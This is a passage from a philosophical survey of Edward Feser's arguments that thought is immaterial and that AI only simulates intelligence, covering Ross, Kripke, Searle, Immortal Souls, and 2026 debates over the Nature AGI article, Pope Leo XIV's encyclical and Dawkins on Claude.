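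A critic could still deny that anyone's thought is ever determinate. Ross said the cost would be "astronomical". If nobody ever really adds or reasons validly, then mathematics and logic are undermined, and so are the sciences that use them. The critic's own argument would not be valid either. And to deny that we ever add, the critic must know exactly what adding would be, which is already a determinate thought.

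Dillard proposed that the critic could use what Kripke called the skeptical solution. On this view, no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition. We say that she does because her answers agree with those of her community. Following Searle, Feser answers that this assumes we know what we mean by "agreement".

Kripke had also considered whether meaning addition by "plus" is a basic, irreducible state, and had called this idea desperate and mysterious. Feser rejects both descriptions, drawing on the Scholastic logicians' distinction between material and formal signs. A material sign, such as smoke or a printed word, has features of its own apart from what it means. A formal sign, such as a concept, is nothing but its meaning, so there can be no question about which meaning it has. If every sign were material, we would need further signs to interpret each one, without end.

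If thoughts are formal signs, no brain state can be a thought, because every brain state has physical features of its own. But a materialist has little reason to grant that thoughts are formal signs. She can agree that some state must stop the regress and hold that it is a brain state, which we know through introspection only by its meaning. Dillard (2014) continued the exchange after the 2013 paper with a further reply to Feser, *Ross revisited*.

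Robert Pasnau's objection was to Aquinas, who inferred that the intellect is immaterial from the fact that it knows universals, such as circularity in general. Pasnau calls this the "content fallacy". It confuses features of a thought with features of what the thought is about, as if a person thinking of a red sports car must have a red thought. Since readers had raised the same objection to Ross, Feser restated both arguments in a valid form:

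1. The objects of thought have a certain property, which entails that they are immaterial.
2. Thought itself has that property too.
3. So thought is immaterial.

For Aquinas the property is universality, since circularity applies to every circle and so does a thought about circles. For Ross it is determinacy. This removes the fallacy, but a critic can now ask whether the property is the same in both premises. Circularity applies to every circle because every circle has it, whereas a thought applies to every circle by being about them all. A printed word can also be about every circle, and it is material. Feser would say that the word gets its generality from the people who use it. He may be right, but then the argument needs an independent reason to think that a brain state could not have such generality on its own.

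### Would a brain pass the test?

If no physical feature of a calculator shows that it is adding, no physical feature of a brain shows it either. Feser accepts this result, though it may look like a refutation of his argument, since people do add and use their brains to do it. He takes it as evidence that adding is more than a brain process. The philosopher Brian Leftow tentatively suggested including the brain's surroundings. Feser answers that a brain together with its environment is just a larger physical system that raises the same question.

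In the 2012 post he considers three things that might settle which program a brain is running:

- **God as the programmer.** Our thoughts would then have their meaning in God's mind and not in ours, as a sentence has its meaning in the mind of its user.
- **Natural selection.** For any program that evolution might have favored, there is another with equal survival value.
- **A purpose built into nature.** Feser takes this possibility seriously, but a materialist cannot use it without giving up the modern conception of matter.

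The third answer is a problem for Feser himself, because if a natural purpose could make it true that a brain is adding, a bodily process would be determinate after all. Dillard had made the related point that on the Aristotelian view a match is directed toward producing flame and heat and nothing else. Feser replied in 2013 that being directed at something is not the same as being determinate, since a vague word also points to a range of meanings without having one definite meaning. In an example he borrowed from Hilary Putnam, a state of a dog's brain evolved because it helped dogs get meat. The dog would be just as satisfied by vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted the same, so nothing makes the state a concept of meat in particular.

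Feser also follows Ross in saying that physical processes only approximate mathematical functions, as a drawn circle approximates a perfect one. This is convincing for shapes but less so for arithmetic, because three stones on a table are exactly three. An Aristotelian who believes in natural kinds cannot easily say that the number depends on how we choose to divide up the stones.

Feser still accepts that we need brains to think. He says we usually take in a thought through a sentence, and the sentence needs sound, ink or a mental image. Damage to the brain can therefore prevent someone from thinking, just as damage to a page can make a sentence unreadable. Feser (2017) adds that the intellect survives the death of the body but cannot do much on its own. He likewise accepts that the brain "maps" described by the philosopher Paul Churchland may well exist, but objects that a map does not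 determine whether an inch stands for one mile or ten.

### Searle and the interpreter

Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, takes it for granted that computers manipulate symbols and denies that this is enough for understanding. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990) he went further and argued that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Feser draws on this second argument:

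1. A physical state is a symbol, or a step in a program, only if some designer or user treats it as one.
2. So a system computes only in relation to minds that interpret it.
3. Whatever depends on minds in this way cannot explain what minds are.
4. So computation cannot explain the mind.

Defenders of computationalism also recognize the problem behind the first premise. Shagrir's *Why We View the Brain as a Computer* (2006) discusses how hard it is to say what separates computing systems from everything else. If every physical system counts as a computer under some interpretation, calling the brain a computer tells us very little.

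Feser thinks Searle is right only about matter as modern philosophers conceive of it. He argued this in a paper, "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again", which he presented at a conference in Berkeley where Searle also spoke (Feser 2014, *Back from Berkeley*). According to a reader's outline in the comments on Feser (2017), he argues in the published version that if natural objects had no purposes of their own, the brain would not be a digital computer; but the brain is one, so natural objects do have purposes of their own.

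The second step seems odd coming from Feser, who had argued in 2012 that programs in the brain cannot explain the mind. A weaker claim, that computational notions correspond to real patterns in nature, fits better with his other work. The Dominican theologian Simon Gaine attributes this view to Feser in *God is an Artificer*, his reply at the conference. On this view, a biologist who speaks of a genetic program may be describing something real, although Aristotle's forms and purposes would describe it better. Feser takes much the same position in *Aristotle's Revenge*, where he agrees with Searle that the world, the brain and the genome are not computers running programs, but disagrees with Searle's view that information is not a real part of nature.

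This amendment has a cost. In Searle's version, nothing in nature computes except for an interpreter, and the argument covers brains and laptops alike. Once Feser allows that organisms have purposes of their own, a brain might have something like a program by nature. To rule out thinking machines he then needs the difference between substances and artifacts. Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, makes the connection by pairing two sets of distinctions:

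| Aristotle | Searle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Intrinsic intentionality | A person who is thinking of rain |
| Artifact | Derived intentionality | The printed word "rain" |
| Aggregate, such as a heap of stones | As-if intentionality | Stones that "want" to roll downhill |

On this scheme a computer belongs with the printed word.

Gaine's own objection was theological. Feser had said that God does not relate to natural things as a craftsman relates to artifacts, but Gaine showed that Aquinas regularly compares God to a craftsman. For Aquinas, a human craftsman can only rearrange existing material, while God gives a thing its whole nature and its purposes. So a computer is an artifact, in the sense Feser needs, because its makers can only give it a function from outside, not simply because it has a maker.

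### The comparison with stage magic

In 2019 Feser put his case more simply for readers of his blog, in a post called "Artificial intelligence and magical thinking". Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* quotes it at length. He starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. People might mistake such technology for magic, Feser says, but that would not make it magic. His argument is this:

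1. Penn and Teller, the stage magicians, use ordinary means to produce the appearance of magic. However good the trick, we know from the means that it is not magic.
2. Computer designers match causal connections to logical relationships, so that a machine's behavior parallels reasoning without the machine's understanding anything.
3. So however good the performance, we know from the means that it is not intelligence.

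The second premise applies to the simplest machines as well as the most complicated. People have built a working computer out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. Feser says that, apart from what its designers intended, it is just a lot of sticks moving about, and that the currents in an electronic computer likewise have no more meaning than those in a toaster.

In the same year he reviewed Gary Smith's *The AI Delusion* for *City Journal*. Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* quotes his comparison of a computer with a slide rule, which does not understand the numbers printed on it. He also repeated Smith's example of a program that searches for the word "betrayal" and so misses a story about betrayal that never uses the word. The example is now out of date, since language models easily recognize such themes. But Feser's conclusion does not depend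 on it, because he thinks that making a simulation more convincing does not bring it any closer to being the real thing.

The comparison adds little to the earlier arguments. We know that sawing a woman in half is a trick because we know how it is done and that nothing in it could be magic. To call a computer's apparent understanding a trick for the same reason, we must already know that no arrangement of causes could amount to understanding. Neurons also respond to the physical features of signals rather than their meanings, so the second premise applies to brains as well as machines. Feser can accept that, as he did in 2012, but only because he has a separate argument that thought is immaterial.

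### *Immortal Souls*

Feser (2024) brings these arguments together in *Immortal Souls*, a 548-page treatise on human nature. According to Dappled Things' *Where Soul Meets Body*, the book has eleven chapters in four parts, on the mind, the body, human nature and the soul, and Feser describes it as a vindication of Plato and a refutation of Hume. He agrees with Plato that the immaterial soul is real, but not that a person is a soul that happens to have a body.

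The third chapter is about the intellect. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) refers readers to it for a defense of his account of intelligence, which he defines by the grasp and use of abstract concepts. On this definition, skill at mathematics or language results from intelligence but does not constitute it. He refers readers to the ninth chapter for his fullest treatment of AI.

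The book's central argument is again the one from Ross. Religion & Liberty's *We Are More Than We Think* illustrates it with a triangle on a whiteboard, which might stand for a pyramid, a slice of pizza, a dunce cap or nothing at all. We cannot determine which by studying the ink or adding a caption, since a caption is only more marks that need interpreting. Feser then argues from the immateriality of the intellect to the immortality of the soul. As Catholic World Report's *A robust philosophical defense of the immortality of the soul* (2024) explains, he holds that a physical thing perishes when its parts separate, and that the intellect has no such parts.

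Much of the book is about the body. Feser draws on Martin Heidegger's idea that we know how to do many things without thinking about them, as when a carpenter uses a hammer. Catholic World Report notes that he also uses recent work on embodied cognition to argue that consciousness depends on the body's place in its surroundings and its readiness to act. This fits his long-held view that thought is a harder problem for materialists than sensation.

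Feser's argument that abstract thought is immaterial counts against machine intellect, but it cannot show that a machine feels nothing, because Thomists count feeling as bodily and grant it to animals that have no intellect. In the 2013 paper, Feser does say that animals that feel differ in kind from living things that do not, and that living things differ in kind from lifeless ones. An argument against machine feeling could start there, but it would have to show that only living things can feel, and neither the quus example nor the triangle on the whiteboard helps to show this.

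## Replies to claims about AI in 2025 and 2026

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, answered yes. Their evidence came from large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on vast amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Feser published a reply on 7 February. LLMs were far more capable than the calculators and Tinkertoys in his earlier examples, but he saw no reason to change his argument.

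### The case in *Nature*

The authors informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires both breadth, which is ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which is strong performance within each. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and rely on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, adds that the authors do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either.

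They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text exchange. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The authors hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers.

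They judge whether a machine understands the same way we judge whether a person does, from what it says and does. They answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his disability did not make him less intelligent. They answer the objection that LLMs do not set their own goals by comparing them to an oracle that gives accurate answers only when asked, which would still be intelligent.

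### Feser's objections to the definition

Feser calls the definition circular. People often use "cognitive" for tasks that require intelligence, and if the authors mean it that way, they have defined intelligence in terms of itself. They could easily fix this by dropping the word, since they also list the domains they have in mind.

He also calls the definition too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. He imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that he has found some. The miner may be right, but he cannot establish that with his definition, since pyrite is yellow too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, gave another example. A table that paired every possible typed question with a good answer would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin grants that such a table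 might have to be larger than the visible universe, but he is arguing only that intelligence cannot be defined as good output.

A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) pointed out that the authors say they are not stipulating a definition. They work from examples, including Einstein, aliens and oracles. This is a reasonable way to begin, since people recognized gold from samples long before anyone knew its atomic number. But people also needed tests to tell gold from pyrite, and Feser can fairly ask what test would tell intelligence from an imitation of it.

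Feser's remaining objection is that the authors mistake properties of intelligence, such as skill at mathematics and language, for its essence. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature because it is H2O, but heavy water has those features too. Brain damage can block such skills in a being that is still intelligent. One of Feser's readers replied that it can also stop a person from forming abstract concepts and reasoning logically, which Feser takes to be the essence of intelligence. Feser could say that the power remains when an injury prevents its use, but someone who defines intelligence by mathematics and language could say the same about those skills.

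The water example also supports the authors' case more than Feser allows. A clear liquid may turn out not to be water, but its clarity is still some reason to think that it is. Feser himself reasoned from properties to essences when he discussed the hydrogen in water. A machine's showing nearly all the skills that flow from intelligence is likewise at least some evidence that it is intelligent.

Feser dismisses evidence of this kind as another version of the Turing test. Turing asked what would lead us to judge that a machine is intelligent, whereas the dispute is about what would make it intelligent. Feser thinks a defender of such evidence can connect the two questions only through scientism or through verificationism, the view that a claim means no more than the evidence that could support it. This requirement is too strong, because a doctor can diagnose a disease from its symptoms without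 believing that the disease is nothing more than its symptoms.

Maudlin offers a better reason for doubt. We judge fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but we would stop trusting our eyes if we knew that many people were working hard to make convincing fakes. Likewise, he says, when we draw conclusions from an LLM's text, we should take into account that engineers built it to produce humanlike text. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, supports this kind of doubt with experiments. When LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but the models gave confident ratings even when there was little evidence and people withheld judgment. The paper also cites pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody supposed that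 the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

These critics treat the matter as one of evidence, so better models could in principle change their minds. Feser rejects this approach, saying that comparing the two views as rival explanations of the evidence is as silly as weighing whether Penn and Teller perform tricks or real magic.

### Syntax and meaning

Feser claims that we already know AI only simulates intelligence, because we know how computers work. He takes his terms from Searle, who died in September 2025 and whom Feser described in a tribute as the main model for his own philosophical writing. Syntax is the shape and arrangement of symbols, and semantics is what they mean. The argument runs as follows:

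1. An AI program responds only to the physical features of the symbols it processes.
2. The meaning of a symbol is not one of its physical features.
3. So the program does not respond to meaning.
4. Nothing can understand symbols without responding to their meaning.
5. So the program does not understand, however good its output.

Feser says this applies to machine learning as much as to older programs. He gives the example of the word "love", which usually, but not always, expresses the concept of love. People can also express the concept without the word. Because the word and the concept usually go together, a program that tracks the word can produce much the same text as someone who grasps the concept.

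The third step is the doubtful one. A coin-sorting machine responds only to size and weight, yet it sorts coins by value because size and weight correlate with value. Feser would say that its makers have exploited this correlation, and that the machine would mistake a foreign coin of the right size and weight for a local one. His opponents think that a system does respond to meaning if its correlations are rich enough and it can use them to answer new questions and correct its own mistakes. Feser's third step assumes that they are wrong. The first reader to comment on his reply in *Catholic World Report* accused him of begging the question, which is the same charge he makes against the *Nature* article.

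Feser does have an independent argument, the argument from determinacy, and he refers readers to *Immortal Souls* for the full case. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to grant the third step, but others can object, as with the comparison to stage magic, that the same is true of neurons. One of his blog readers asked how people learn what words mean, since a child has only sounds, gestures and objects to go on. Feser's reply to *Nature* does not answer this question, and it persuades only those who already agree that meaning needs more than physical processing.

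Studies of what happens inside LLMs have not settled the matter. A commenter at Leiter Reports who had co-written reviews of such studies cited evidence that models plan before they answer and learn new patterns from the text they are given. This is evidence against the popular idea that an LLM only recombines phrases from its training data. But Feser would ask what makes an internal state represent a plan, rather than merely play a role that researchers describe as planning.

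Another commenter there reached a conclusion close to Feser's without using Searle. The commenter argued that intelligence directs itself toward its own goals, while a tool has only the goals its users give it, which is nearly Feser's distinction between substances and artifacts. The reviewer of the internal studies answered that reasoning models already set their own subgoals, and that companies avoid giving their products more independence because it would be dangerous. A Thomist would reply that a subgoal adopted to fulfil a user's request still derives from the user's goal.

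Chen and his colleagues do not appear to have answered Feser. They discuss a related objection, that LLMs have no model of the world, and reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen in different circumstances. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, observed that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Chen and his colleagues do not address. They assume that the right abilities are enough for understanding, while Feser assumes that they are not.

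In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) defends their side at greater length. He argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, they need information to be available to many parts of a system at once, which current models can manage. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machines cannot understand because they feel nothing, but it does not answer Feser's objection, which is about meaning.

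### What AI's mistakes and successes show

In the same passage, Feser says that AI programs can often be "tripped up" in ways that reveal that they do not understand what they are saying. His argument does not depend on this observation. He adds that more data or better algorithms might remove such errors, but would only produce a more convincing simulation. The first commenter at Catholic World Report thought the observation trivial, since people can be tripped up too.

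In their reply to the *Nature* article, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe LLMs as brittle, sensitive to the framing of a prompt and inconsistent outside carefully designed tests. They cite medical research from 2025 in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the material. This inconsistency gives Feser's remark some support, because we expect someone who understands a question to still understand it when the wording changes slightly. But the models in that research are now out of date.

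Some AI errors differ in kind from the ones Feser describes. In February, a commenter at Leiter Reports wrote that LLMs asked to draw a possum and label its parts would label a foot "ear". Another thought this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had trained the visual components separately and added them later. He said that LLMs also often miss some of the cats in a picture, while simpler AI programs built to detect objects find them reliably. Such mistakes do little to support a Thomist argument like Feser's. He counts seeing as a bodily power, so a model's visual errors are failures at something he thinks matter can do.

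Later in 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic used the company's model Claude to help produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The top tier in the *Nature* article requires discoveries of about this importance, though Claude did not make this one alone.

Some critics of AI had based their case on the claim that such things would not happen. A commenter at Leiter Reports wrote in February that there was no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the proofs that models had by then found for some lesser problems, arguing that they mainly recombined existing techniques. Feser made no such prediction, so the proof does not refute him. He could even use proof-checking software to illustrate his view, since it checks a proof entirely by the form of the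 symbols and nobody thinks it understands the theorem. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but Feser can say that the difference is only one of difficulty.

The proof weakens his comparison with stage magic. A magician only pretends to saw a woman in half, but a proof that survives checking is a real proof, and mathematicians can build on it whether or not Claude understood it. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* includes the proof among examples of AI's skill at "mimicking human achievement", but no human had achieved this. Feser could reply that the symbols are a proof only because people can read them as one. That would protect his principle, but he would have to accept that something without any intellect can do some of the work of a great mathematician.

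In February, two readers of his blog had asked whether his view implies that computers will never be able to do some things. Another reader answered for him that his view concerns what a machine understands, however impressive its behavior. If that is right, no test result could count for or against the principle, including failures such as mislabeled possums.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Feser (2026) turned to AI's effects on society in *Leo XIV contra the new Babel*, an essay of 2 June 2026 about Pope Leo XIV's newly issued first encyclical, or teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He complains that many commentators took the encyclical for a document about AI with irrelevant remarks about slavery and war attached. He reads it as a successor to *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 response to industrial capitalism. Leo XIII rejected both socialism and laissez-faire, defending private property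 but denying that a market wage is necessarily just.

Feser reads Leo XIV as taking the same approach to an economic order built on computers, smartphones, social media and AI. This order is not bad in itself, but its present form results partly from laws and customs that people can change. Two principles of Catholic social teaching should guide those changes. Solidarity means that people have obligations to their families, their countries and mankind as a whole. Subsidiarity means that larger bodies should help smaller ones when necessary and otherwise leave them to run their own affairs.

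Only some of the dangers Feser identifies involve AI directly. He warns that new technology may eliminate jobs and leave workers with no way to retrain. People with technical expertise gain power and tend to see every problem as one their technology can solve. Too much emphasis on intelligence devalues ordinary labor and the majority who live by it. Algorithms seem objective but reflect their designers' biases. He also lists the spread of false stories and pornography, social media's hold over children, the monitoring of what people buy and watch, and the cheap labor that keeps the system running.

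None of these dangers depends on whether machines think. A reader of Feser's February reply in Catholic World Report remarked that many jobs do not require human-level intelligence. Even if Feser is right that machines can imitate thought without thinking, workers have just as much reason to fear that machines will replace them.

Feser puts transhumanism, the ambition to overcome human limits through technology, "above all" the other dangers. In his summary of Pope Leo's view, transhumanists treat human nature as malleable, blur the line between people and machines, and expect human ingenuity to provide the salvation that comes only from grace. Leo compares a society built on such pride to the Tower of Babel and contrasts it with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem. He adds that Christianity already offers a true transhumanism, in which God raises people above their limits without erasing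 their nature. This criticism depends on a view of what people are, so Feser's philosophy matters more to it than to the argument about jobs.

In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, have no moral conscience, and do not understand what they produce. Some critics complained that he gives no argument. Feser answers that the encyclical is meant to guide people who already accept this assessment, and that others have supplied the arguments, as he does in *Immortal Souls*. He describes the purpose of an encyclical fairly, but the paragraph still offers no support for its claims to readers who disagree.

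Leo's reason for denying that AI systems understand differs from Feser's. He says they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. For a Thomist, a lack of feelings or a body cannot by itself rule out understanding, since Aquinas held that angels understand without either. Feser's arguments about meaning support Leo's denial that AI understands, but not his denial that it feels.

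### Is "Is AI conscious?" the right question?

A month earlier, Richard Dawkins had raised the question of whether AI can feel. Olson (2026), in *AI’s Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings*, reported that Dawkins spent three days talking with Claude, was moved by its comments on his unpublished novel, and came to believe that it was conscious. Rationale's *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* (2026) describes him as less certain. He argued that Claude's abilities are hard to make sense of without some inner experience. Haggstrom (2026), in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, noted that Dawkins takes Turing's question, "Can machines think?", to be about consciousness, whereas most readers take it to be about intelligence.

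Feser devoted part of *The Last Superstition* to attacking Dawkins, but he does not seem to have responded to this article. On his blog from May to mid-June, Feser (2026) wrote about political authority, the Iran war, the philosopher Barry Stroud, the encyclical and the mechanical picture of nature. His general position suggests the reply that a subtle comment on a novel would at most be evidence of intellect. Dogs have experiences but cannot comment on novels, so the ability to comment on one is a poor guide to whether something has experiences.

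Joshua Hochschild, another philosopher who draws on the Scholastics, makes that kind of distinction his main point in *What Scholasticism Can Teach Us About AI Consciousness* (2026). He calls the question whether AI is conscious "too abstract and vague" and divides it into several. He distinguishes forms of consciousness, including sensation, memory, aesthetic appreciation and abstract reasoning, and asks whether each depends on a body, whether that body must be alive, and whether that form of consciousness could move to another body or exist without one.

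Like Feser, Hochschild rejects functionalism, and he defends the pope's remark that there is an "ontological difference" between what human artists do and what generative AI does. He also says explicitly that engineers might make a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a person, but that a real difference would remain. Feser's principle allows for this too, but his remark about tripping programs up encourages readers to look for the difference in the programs' mistakes.

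The two philosophers differ more in how they argue. Feser tells the *Nature* authors that the matter is already settled, while Hochschild asks defenders of AI consciousness to consider a possibility that their functionalism excludes from the start. People who do not share Hochschild's metaphysics are more likely to listen to him than to Feser. Feser's reply also leaves much of the subject untouched, because he defines intelligence by abstract concepts and reasoning and so addresses only one of the forms of consciousness on Hochschild's list.
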